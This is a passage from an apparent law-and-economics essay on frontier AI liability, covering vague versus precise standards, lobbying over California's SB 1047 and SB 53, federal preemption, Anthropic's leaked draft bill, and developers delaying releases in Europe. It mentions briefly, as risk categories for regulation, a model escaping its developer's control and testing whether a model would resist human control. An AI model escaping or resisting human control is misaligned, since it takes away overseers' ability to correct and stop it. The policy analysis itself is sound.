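
The result reverses when a firm needs advance approval from a cautious regulator who readily approves only plans well above the minimum. Suppose each point by which a developer beats the standard adds one percentage point to its chance of approval. A developer with 60 points of work has a 10% chance under a clear standard of 50. If the standard is equally likely to be 30 or 70, the chance is 30% half the time and zero otherwise, or 15% overall. Developers facing an approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act might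 therefore have less reason to ask for clarity.

### What a change in the law is worth

Companies can lobby for a clearer duty, a weaker duty, a shield from lawsuits, or preemption of state law. Of these, only a clearer duty addresses vagueness alone. The table continues the example with targeted enforcement and a $200 million sanction.

| Law after the lobbying | Safety work, in points | Cost per model | Saving per model |
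|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard of 30 or 70 | 50 | $45 million | None |
| Clear standard of 60 | 60 | $36 million | $9 million |
| Clear standard of 50 | 50 | $25 million | $20 million |
| Clear standard of 30 | 30 | $9 million | $36 million |
| Complete shield from liability | 0 | $0 | $45 million |

A shielded developer would still do some safety work, to keep its customers and for its own reasons, so the ranking of the savings matters more than the zeros. A clear standard of 30 saves the developer $36 million, of which $20 million is because the standard is clear and $16 million is because it is weak.

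The effect of federal preemption on developers would depend on what replaced state law. If Congress replaced fifty states' standards with one precise federal rule, developers would gain clarity. If it replaced them with a single vague duty, developers would still have to guess what the courts would require. If it displaced state liability law without replacing it, developers would be shielded from liability under that law.

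The developer would not pay for a 51st point of safety work, but it might pay a lot to change the law, because a new law would cover every later model. Suppose the law would apply to the developer's next five models, and a campaign would raise its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign would then be worth up to $10 million for a clear standard of 50 and up to $22.5 million for a complete shield. The developer should campaign for clarity only if doing so would raise the chance of passage more than 2.25 times as much as campaigning for a shield would.

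A successful campaign for clarity also benefits competitors. With four rivals of the same size, the industry would gain $50 million from the campaign, but each company would prefer that the others pay for it. Trade associations and shared political committees partly solve this problem. A large developer might also favour a strict, clear rule because smaller rivals would find it harder to meet.

### California's SB 1047

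State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, combined a vague standard with enforcement before any harm occurred. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could have sued developers whose protocols were inadequate, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance.

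In July, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to remove most of the enforcement before harm and abolish the new agency. Companies would publish protocols but choose the contents themselves. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic argued that best practices were still a matter of original research, so the state might well require the wrong ones. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

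Anthropic's letter suggests that companies do not always want clear duties. The company asked for precision about which models the bill covered, including a numerical threshold for modified versions of existing models. But it preferred to define how careful a developer had to be through a general duty that courts would apply after a disaster. It also asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, which would have weakened a rule that was already precise.

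Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since developers knew more about their models than a new agency would. But enforcement after harm is also cheaper for developers, because victims may fail to prove causation. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB-1047 Amendments*, a LessWrong post, also raised the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay the damages it owes. The letter does not show which consideration mattered more to Anthropic.

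In August the legislature adopted many of the changes. The bill now required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The new phrase was no more precise, but courts had applied it for generations, and it sounded less like a guarantee of the outcome. The legislature also dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

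A week later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". One benefit it cited was a clearer standard of care, because the bill linked a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. Anthropic still worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

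Other companies wanted more than a change of wording. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the amended bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Meta had objected to the bill's vagueness, complaining that it relied on standards that did not exist, but had also complained that it endangered openly released models and would split regulation between states. Google also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, supported it.

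The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, called the bill "troublingly vague" under the fifth of seven headings in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm also objected to criminal penalties for false certifications, to new civil liability, and to fines of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It called the $100 million threshold arbitrary, although a dollar figure is about as precise as a law can be. It pointed out that liability under existing law was limited because contracts between developers and users blocked many claims. Clearer wording would have addressed only a small part of these objections. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing".

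Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but contains no general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which suggests it objected to the earlier bill more for being too specific than for being vague.

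### Preemption, shields and campaign money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. A critical analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee warned that "regulating" includes common law and product liability claims, so the freeze would block suits over deaths caused by AI. The House text exempted some laws that apply to everyone, and its supporters could argue that this exemption covered ordinary negligence law. If the critics were right, a measure presented as relief from conflicting state rules would also have protected AI companies from such suits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

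Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the freeze and for federal transparency rules, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill and an executive order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* described a leaked version of the order, which called SB 53 "complex and burdensome". Most of SB 53's duties are fairly precise, so this complaint, too, was not about vagueness. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but President Trump signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

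The 2026 proposals in Congress offered developers different deals. Trahan and Obernolte's Great American AI Act would have paired its federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Senate negotiators' bill, as Stan described it, would give developers one vague duty in place of many. A company that accepted the Senate deal would seem to care more about how many lawmakers it had to satisfy than about how precisely they wrote their laws.

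An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have done little to make the law clearer, because "reckless" is as general as "reasonable". It would mainly have freed developers from paying for ordinary carelessness in the largest disasters.

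Companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework and campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

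These totals do not measure how much the donors would pay to avoid liability, because the donors also care about disclosure rules, data centres and competition with China. Many of Leading the Future's early advertisements were about other subjects, such as immigration. The pooled donations fit the idea that companies share the benefits of a legal change, though Anthropic's donation shows that the industry does not agree on which change it wants. There is no evidence that any developer paid for its campaign by cutting safety work, so lobbying spending may come on top of safety spending rather than replace it.

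### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company said the text reflected a policy framework it had promoted since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report an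 imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it would not shield developers from damages. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the bill preserved state common law on liability and that a company below the bill's thresholds could still be liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects much of it. He argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone.

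Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, acknowledges that Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape containment than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, but considers it much weaker overall. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

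Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. The draft might therefore rule out the kind of order that the four advocacy groups requested in San Francisco a month later. Families could still sue for damages after a disaster.

The draft resembles Anthropic's 2024 position, since it leaves negligence law in place and restricts what officials can do before harm occurs. It differs in letting only Congress tighten the rules, which is harder to explain. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that a more prescriptive system could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The draft appeared just over two years later and, as Hashim notes, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

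Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and might need revision. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states kept a larger role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He also said the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never used the power. He made these concessions after a leak, so they are weaker evidence of the company's original preferences than the draft is.

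### Do companies dislike vagueness, or liability?

A sceptic could explain most of this record without Baker and Raskolnikov's account. On this view, companies oppose both clear and vague liability because they want to pay less, and they complain of vagueness because it sounds better than asking for protection. Andreessen Horowitz's letter and OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fit this reading well. Anthropic's record fits neither account neatly, because the company has repeatedly accepted a vague duty enforced by lawsuits but has resisted official control before harm occurs.

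A developer's opposition to a clear, strict rule does not show which account is correct. In the example above, a developer that dislikes only the cost of vagueness would still reject a clear standard of 70, because it costs $49 million to meet, but should accept a clear standard of 60. Telling the accounts apart therefore requires an estimate of what the vague law already costs, and no frontier developer has published one.

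Court rulings could provide better evidence of whether companies lobby because they object to vagueness or to liability itself. If judges required specific, fairly demanding testing, companies that had objected only to vagueness should lobby less afterwards. Companies that object to liability should lobby more, because an expensive duty would be harder to escape. Researchers could also compare lobbying in states where expected damages are similar but the standards differ in precision.

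A legislature could learn more about whether developers want clarity by offering to replace the general duty of care with a demanding list of tests and seeing which developers supported it. Strict liability proposals such as the CLAIM Act already offer a rougher version of this check, because they need no standard of care. Private drafts and lobbying records would be better evidence than public letters, since a company has reason to ask for clarity in public even if it wants something else.

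## When do developers move or withhold products?

A developer that cannot change a law can threaten to leave the jurisdiction. It could move its incorporation, staff or training runs, or stop releasing models in that market. Liability for injuries usually depends on where people are hurt, so moving everything except sales leaves a developer about as exposed as before.

### What each kind of move changes

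Changing the place of incorporation is the cheapest way for a developer to move, but it does the least to limit liability for harm. The law of the place of incorporation governs dealings between a company's directors and shareholders, but not what the company owes to third parties it injures.

Moving its headquarters has a slightly larger effect on where a developer can be sued. An American company can be sued over any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. If a developer incorporated in Delaware moved from California to Texas, people in Nevada harmed by a computer worm might no longer be able to sue it in California, but they could sue in Texas. Californians injured by the product in California could still sue there.

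The location of a training run matters most when a law regulates training itself. During a British copyright trial in 2025, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The EU has tried to close this gap through the AI Act, which requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. More generally, *EADC* (2026), a paper on testing models for legal compliance, points out that the EU's rules can cover AI systems that foreign companies offer there.

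Withholding a model from a market reduces the developer's liability there, but mainly its liability to people who would have used the model. A criminal elsewhere can still use the model to write a worm that reaches computers in that market. Withdrawal therefore protects a developer better against suits like *Garcia* than against suits over a catastrophe.

### Suing and collecting across borders

A court needs jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a case, before it can award damages against an out-of-state company. An American state court generally has it if the company deliberately served the state's market and the injury is related to that business. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let people injured in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in those states. Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere, but it advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. An AI developer with subscribers in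 every state is in a similar position.

A company that has avoided a state has a better defence against being sued there. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey worker could not sue an English manufacturer in his state's courts over a machine that had injured his hand. The manufacturer had sold to the United States through a distributor but had not targeted New Jersey. A developer that blocked users in New Jersey could make a similar argument if a worm written elsewhere with its model did damage there, and the victims might have to sue in the developer's home state. For claims under federal law, courts can sometimes consider a foreign company's business with the whole country. A federal liability statute could therefore reach some foreign developers that no single state could.

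The court must also choose which place's law to apply. In personal injury cases, most American states usually apply the law of the place of injury unless another state has a closer connection. The EU's general rule is also to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. A developer's terms of use may specify another law or require arbitration, but those terms do not bind a stranger whose computer the worm destroys. Moving between American states changes little because, as Weil argues, the basic principles of negligence are very similar in all of them.

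Collecting a judgment from a foreign company can be harder than winning it. The United States has no general treaty that obliges foreign courts to enforce its civil judgments, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce punitive damages. Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese maker of drywall that corroded wiring in American homes, at first ignored a lawsuit and later refused to pay the judgment. In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. It paid that judgment the next year and agreed in 2019 to settle most of the remaining claims for $248 million. American courts had leverage because Taishan's corporate group wanted access to the American market. They would have much less over a foreign developer that only gave away model weights and had no American assets or customers.

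### When leaving a market pays

A developer gains by leaving a market if

expected liability avoided + compliance cost avoided > profit earned there before these costs.

A cost gives a developer a reason to leave a jurisdiction only if leaving would remove it. If victims of a computer worm could still sue the developer after it left, their claims would give it no reason to go.

Suppose a developer earns $10 a year from each user before legal costs and expects to pay $3 per user in damages that it could avoid by leaving. Complying with local law costs $20 million a year in any market, because the developer needs the same lawyers and tests whether it has one million users or 100 million. All figures in the table are invented.

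| Market | Users | Profit before legal costs | Liability avoided by leaving | Compliance cost | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country | 1 million | $10 million | $3 million | $20 million | −$13 million |
| California | 15 million | $150 million | $45 million | $20 million | $85 million |
| European Union | 100 million | $1 billion | $300 million | $20 million | $680 million |

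The developer would leave the small country, but it would stay in California unless compliance cost more than $105 million a year, and in the EU unless it cost more than $700 million. A threat to leave is more believable where leaving would save money. Meta carried out such a threat in Canada in August 2023, when it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram rather than pay publishers under a new law. It gave up one feature in a medium-sized market and kept the rest of its business there.

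Fines based on worldwide sales make small markets even easier to leave. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). If a country that supplied 1% of a developer's turnover copied that maximum, and the developer had a 30% profit margin, its profit there would be 0.3% of its worldwide turnover. That is a tenth of the maximum fine, so a 10% chance of the fine each year would cancel the profit. In a market that supplied 20% of turnover, the profit would be twice the maximum fine. Frontier developers may also stay in a large market at a loss if they expect it to become profitable.

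Vagueness gives a developer a further reason to delay. Suppose a new product would earn $60 million in its first year if regulators read a vague rule leniently, but lose $40 million if they read it strictly, and both readings are equally likely. Launching now earns $10 million on average. If the regulators will announce their reading in three months, the developer can wait and launch only if the reading is lenient. It then has a half chance of earning $45 million in the remaining nine months and otherwise earns nothing, which averages $22.5 million. If the developer were certain to earn $10 million, it would launch at once, because waiting would only lose it three months of earnings.

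Waiting for legal clarity is less useful under negligence law, because no court will interpret the standard before someone launches a product. A cautious developer might therefore wait for a rival to launch and be sued first.

### The threat to leave California

In August 2024 OpenAI warned in a letter that SB 1047, California's proposed safety law, would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Fortune (2024) reported this as a claim that companies would leave. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill covered any company doing business in California. His reply is persuasive about companies that would keep selling there, but founders might still start their next company elsewhere because they dislike the state's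 politics or fear later laws.

The only concrete step reported at the time was a pause in OpenAI's plans to expand its San Francisco offices. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation* attributed both the pause and the reason for it, uncertainty about regulation, to unnamed sources. The pause came during a campaign against the bill, so it is weak evidence that the company would have moved.

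Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody can know whether it would have driven developers away. After he signed the lighter SB 53 a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, but because of the state's review of the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and the state attorney general announced the next month that it had committed to stay. That dispute concerned the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. California had authority over those assets partly because they were in the state, so leaving might have made more difference in that dispute than in a suit over an injury.

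Evidence from air pollution law shows that some firms move production in response to regulation. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Amendments to the Clean Air Act put stricter limits on factories in counties with dirty air, so some firms faced much more regulation than others in the same industry. Hanna estimated that the amendments led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The growth was not concentrated in developing countries, where it might have been if firms had simply looked for the weakest rules.

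A manufacturer can avoid American limits on factory smoke by producing in Canada and still sell its goods in the United States. The closest equivalent for AI is a law on how developers train models or use them internally, which a developer might avoid by moving that work abroad. A developer cannot avoid liability for injuries in California by moving abroad if it continues to sell there.

### Products delayed in Europe

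Companies have withheld AI products from the EU more often than they have moved offices. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to their US releases. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

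GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets mainly to regulation. In nine cases it found other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. It relied on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators rather than an unfinished product. Some gaps between launches have no stated cause. For example, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reported that Muse would initially be available only in the United States, but gave no legal reason.

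Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its application to training on personal data. Images, audio and live video caused more trouble than text. Companies withheld more from the EU than from the UK, which has broadly similar data protection law and a smaller market, so market size alone does not explain their decisions. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. The slow clarification fits the waiting example above, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of a higher chance of being fined.

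In 2024 Meta decided to withhold from the EU a version of its Llama model that handled images as well as text, calling the regulatory environment "unpredictable", but planned to release it in the UK, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's licence for the models then excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. People can still copy published weights across a border, so a developer can't withhold an open-weight model from a region as completely as it can block access to a chatbot.

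Delay can also give a company time to change a product. Ireland's data protection authority asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. When its assistant, Meta AI, later reached Europe, it offered only text features and Meta had not trained it on EU users' data, according to The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*. Europeans got a less capable assistant later than Americans did, but the law also protected some of their data. An assessment of the law should count both effects. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, who wants policymakers to consider delays when they design rules.

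Most of the delays were short or affected less important models. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although European software developers could build on it from the start. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators clarified the rules or because the companies became more commercial and hired more compliance staff. GovAI found no case of a company delaying or withholding a public release in either market from January to May 2026. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be the larger obstacle, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos.

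GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has begun to use its authority over foreign developers. In November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Apple has withheld a product because of competition law. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that its new assistant would not ship on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to open themselves to rivals. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that regulators rejected an 18-month rollout plan and that Apple gave no new date. This is Apple's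 account of the negotiation, and Apple had reason to make the law look harmful. Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs in the EU, so it withheld only the versions it said it could not reconcile with the law.

### Why Meta refused the EU code

A developer can refuse a voluntary code without leaving the market. On 18 July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Kaplan said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). Meta kept operating in Europe, where it still had to comply with the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

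Meta's complaint about uncertainty is odd, because the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories more legal certainty than other developers get. The code's wording might still be unclear, or Meta might have feared that signing would commit it to extra duties. Kaplan's objection to the code's scope suggests that the burden of complying mattered too. A developer can reasonably prefer a vague duty to a clearer one if the clearer one is demanding enough. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

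A year later, Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, five days before the labelling duties took effect. Google also signed, and both companies warned against adding regulatory complexity (PPC Land, 2026). Meta's refusal in 2025 was therefore not a step towards leaving Europe or a rejection of every EU code.

### Rivals beyond the courts' reach

Even if developers stay, liability could make their models more expensive or more restricted, and users could switch to open-weight models from companies that American or European courts cannot easily reach. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models that anyone can download.

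Price alone is unlikely to make many users switch developers. In the example above, liability costs $3 per user a year, a little over 1% of the $240 a user pays for a $20 monthly subscription. Restrictions give users a stronger reason to switch, especially those who want help that a careful developer refuses, such as a criminal planning a computer worm.

Victims can still sue domestic businesses that use a foreign model. A hospital or software company that builds a product on downloaded weights owes its own duty of care to the people it might injure. Under American product liability law, a seller can be liable along with the manufacturer. Many states excuse sellers that did nothing wrong, but some of them don't when the victim cannot sue the manufacturer or collect from it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim against the importer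 or the manufacturer's European representative. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the defect.

Liability for sellers and deployers can discourage them from choosing a poorly tested model, which gives foreign developers who want business customers some reason to test. But a deployer cannot repeat the original training, and it may lack the expertise to find a hidden danger or the money to pay for a disaster. Its liability also does not help against a criminal who runs the weights on a private machine.

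That gap weakens the case for liability but doesn't remove it. If a developer's safeguards block 100 people who would each have caused harm, and 60 of them switch to an open-weight model with which they succeed half as often, they cause 30 harms instead of 100. If the open-weight model were equally capable, they would cause 60. The safeguards would prevent nothing only if the models were equally capable and all 100 people switched. The benefit of safeguards therefore shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

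## Would precise rules, strict liability or safe harbours deter better?

A legislature that dislikes the effects of a vague standard can write precise rules, make developers pay for harm however careful they were (strict liability), or protect developers from liability if they meet stated conditions (safe harbours). The table compares these options on how much care developers take, what outsiders learn, the consequences of legal mistakes, and how well the law keeps up with new technology.

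| | Care taken | Information revealed | Cost of error | Keeping up with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | Too much or too little, depending on the odds in court | Lawsuits expose documents, and fear of exposure discourages testing | Courts misjudge one developer at a time | Courts can use new knowledge, but years after a release |
| Precise rules | What the rules require and little more | Every developer runs the listed tests | One bad rule misdirects every developer | Officials must rewrite the rules |
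| Strict liability | The right amount, if developers always pay | Developers gain by finding risks they would pay for | Courts can still err on causation and damages | Developers choose their own precautions |
| Safe harbour | What the conditions require and little more | Certifiers see test results, and fewer cases reach trial | A weak certifier protects careless developers | Certifiers can revise their criteria faster than legislatures can |

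### When precise rules are worth writing

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work once, in advance, when they write a rule. A standard takes less work to write, but every company then pays lawyers to predict what it means, and courts have to decide what it requires after each accident. Rules are therefore worth writing when people often do much the same thing, while standards suit rare and varied cases. Because a rule is easier to learn, more people learn it and obey it.

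Suppose a rule on testing costs $30 million to write and cuts the cost of legal advice for each release from $3 million to $1 million. If five developers each release four models a year, the rule saves $40 million in its first year. If new methods make it obsolete after six months, it saves only $20 million, which is less than it cost to write. But if the rule also prevented $2 million of expected harm per release, it would pay for itself in four and a half months.

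Rules suit some duties much better than others, because disasters are rare but releases, security checks and incident reports recur. A deadline for reporting stolen model weights can stay the same for years, while a test of whether a model would resist human control may need rewriting for each generation of models.

Kaplow doubted the common assumption that a standard lets the law take more detail into account, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) explain in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*. A court deciding one case has little reason to carry out an elaborate analysis, but a rule that will govern many cases can justify one. An agency could spend a year studying how to test models for hacking skills, while a jury might hear two experts disagree about it for an afternoon. But if the agency overlooks an important test, every developer may skip it.

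### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend changing the form of the law over time. Governments would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and make them more specific as good practice emerged. Some duties could be specific from the start, including the categories of information that developers must report. The proposal makes seven assumptions:

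- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier AI developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

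Schuett and colleagues want regulators to examine developers' practices closely before anything goes wrong, rather than leave enforcement of the vague principles to lawsuits. Regulators would have access to internal information and the power to correct bad practices. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. California's SB 53 also mixes precise and loosely worded duties but does not provide such close supervision.

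The assumption that developers can cope with legal uncertainty rests on their being few and wealthy. Wealth helps a company survive an unexpected judgment, but it does not ensure that the company takes the right amount of care. Close supervision could reduce that problem if officials told developers in advance what level of care they considered adequate.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned incentives could be a reason to favour either principles or rules. A company that puts profit ahead of safety might exploit a loose principle, or it might follow detailed rules to the letter while ignoring their purpose. They would prefer more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders could develop new ones about as well as the companies, or if legal certainty were a main goal. American nuclear regulation took roughly the opposite order, starting with concrete rules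 written by in-house experts and adding a more principle-based approach later.

### A minimum below the ideal

Governments can also combine precise rules with negligence law. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) study a system in which regulators enforce a minimum level of care before an accident and victims can still sue afterwards. They conclude that the best minimum is usually below the ideal level of care. The published version (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) keeps this result.

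The minimum works by changing what a firm expects from the courts. Courts may still demand more care than the minimum, but the model assumes that they never demand less, which rules out the most lenient verdicts. At any level of care above the minimum, the firm is therefore more likely to lose in court than it would be without the minimum, and it gains more from a little extra care.

In the earlier illustration, the best level of risk for society was 1%, but the developer ran a 1.22% risk of a $10 billion disaster when the courts' typical error was a factor of 4.5. In this model, a ban on risks above about 3% would lead the developer to choose 1%, even though its 1.22% risk was already well within the limit. A ban on risks above 1% would lead it to choose about 0.74%, and the extra care would cost more than the expected harm it prevented. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster this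 precisely, so a real rule would have to require particular tests or safeguards.

A regulatory minimum makes matters worse if liability alone already causes too much care. Kolstad and colleagues identify three causes of too little care: great legal uncertainty, expensive further precautions and an expectation that courts will be lenient. They give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard is highly uncertain.

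In the model, victims always sue and firms can always pay. If victims could never win, the minimum would have to equal the ideal, because nothing else would make firms careful. In the illustration, the best limit tightens from about 3% to about 1.5% if 80% of the suits that should succeed do so, and to the ideal 1% if only 65% do. Victims of an AI disaster might well find it hard to prove causation, so a very lenient minimum would be risky.

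Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. The original calculation used the average harm from all accidents, but a firm pays only when a court finds it liable. If courts demand more care after especially bad accidents, the harm in cases where firms are found liable will be above average. The proof works if damages equal the harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident is unrelated to the court's view of proper care. After an unusually destructive AI attack, jurors might set damages above the harm expected beforehand, which would strengthen the developer's incentive to take care.

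The legal effect of complying with a minimum standard matters at least as much as how strict the standard is. If meeting the 3% limit protected the developer from all lawsuits, the developer would run a 3% risk.

### Does uncertainty suppress useful models?

An uncertain law can affect how carefully a developer acts once it decides to release a model, but it may also stop the developer from releasing one at all. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that this matters when a product benefits society more than it benefits the company selling it.

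In their model, some firms have safe designs that need no further precautions, while others have unsafe designs that do. After an accident, a court can see what precautions a firm took but may misjudge whether its design needed more. A firm with a safe design may therefore have to pay damages, and that risk may keep it out of the market.

Suppose a new model would be worth $200 million to society, but its developer would earn only $30 million from it. The model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and no known precaution would lower that risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so releasing the model has an expected net benefit to society of $100 million. But if the damage occurred and courts had a 40% chance of wrongly blaming the developer, it would expect to pay $40 million in damages and would withhold the model.

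Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a regulator could sort safe designs from unsafe ones in advance and reduce the liability of firms with safe designs. The regulator will make mistakes too. Full protection from liability is best if even an unsafe product without precautions does more good than harm. If it does more harm than good, the law should reduce damages without eliminating them, because some liability would keep some of the unsafe designs that the regulator approved by mistake off the market.

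In the example, suppose the regulator mistakenly approves an unsafe model. If the model has a 1.5% chance of causing the disaster, expected harm is $150 million, and society still gains from the release. At 3%, expected harm is $300 million, and society loses. Full protection is therefore hard to justify for models that could cause a catastrophe if the regulator misjudged them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer similarly think full protection might suit some very valuable drugs but not cars or aeroplanes.

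Legal uncertainty has better effects in two other models. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) models an authority that cannot observe how much a firm gains from an action. The authority sets a legal threshold and fines firms that appear to be above it. If everyone could measure the threshold perfectly, every firm below it would act, however little it gained, and a large enough fine would stop every firm above it.

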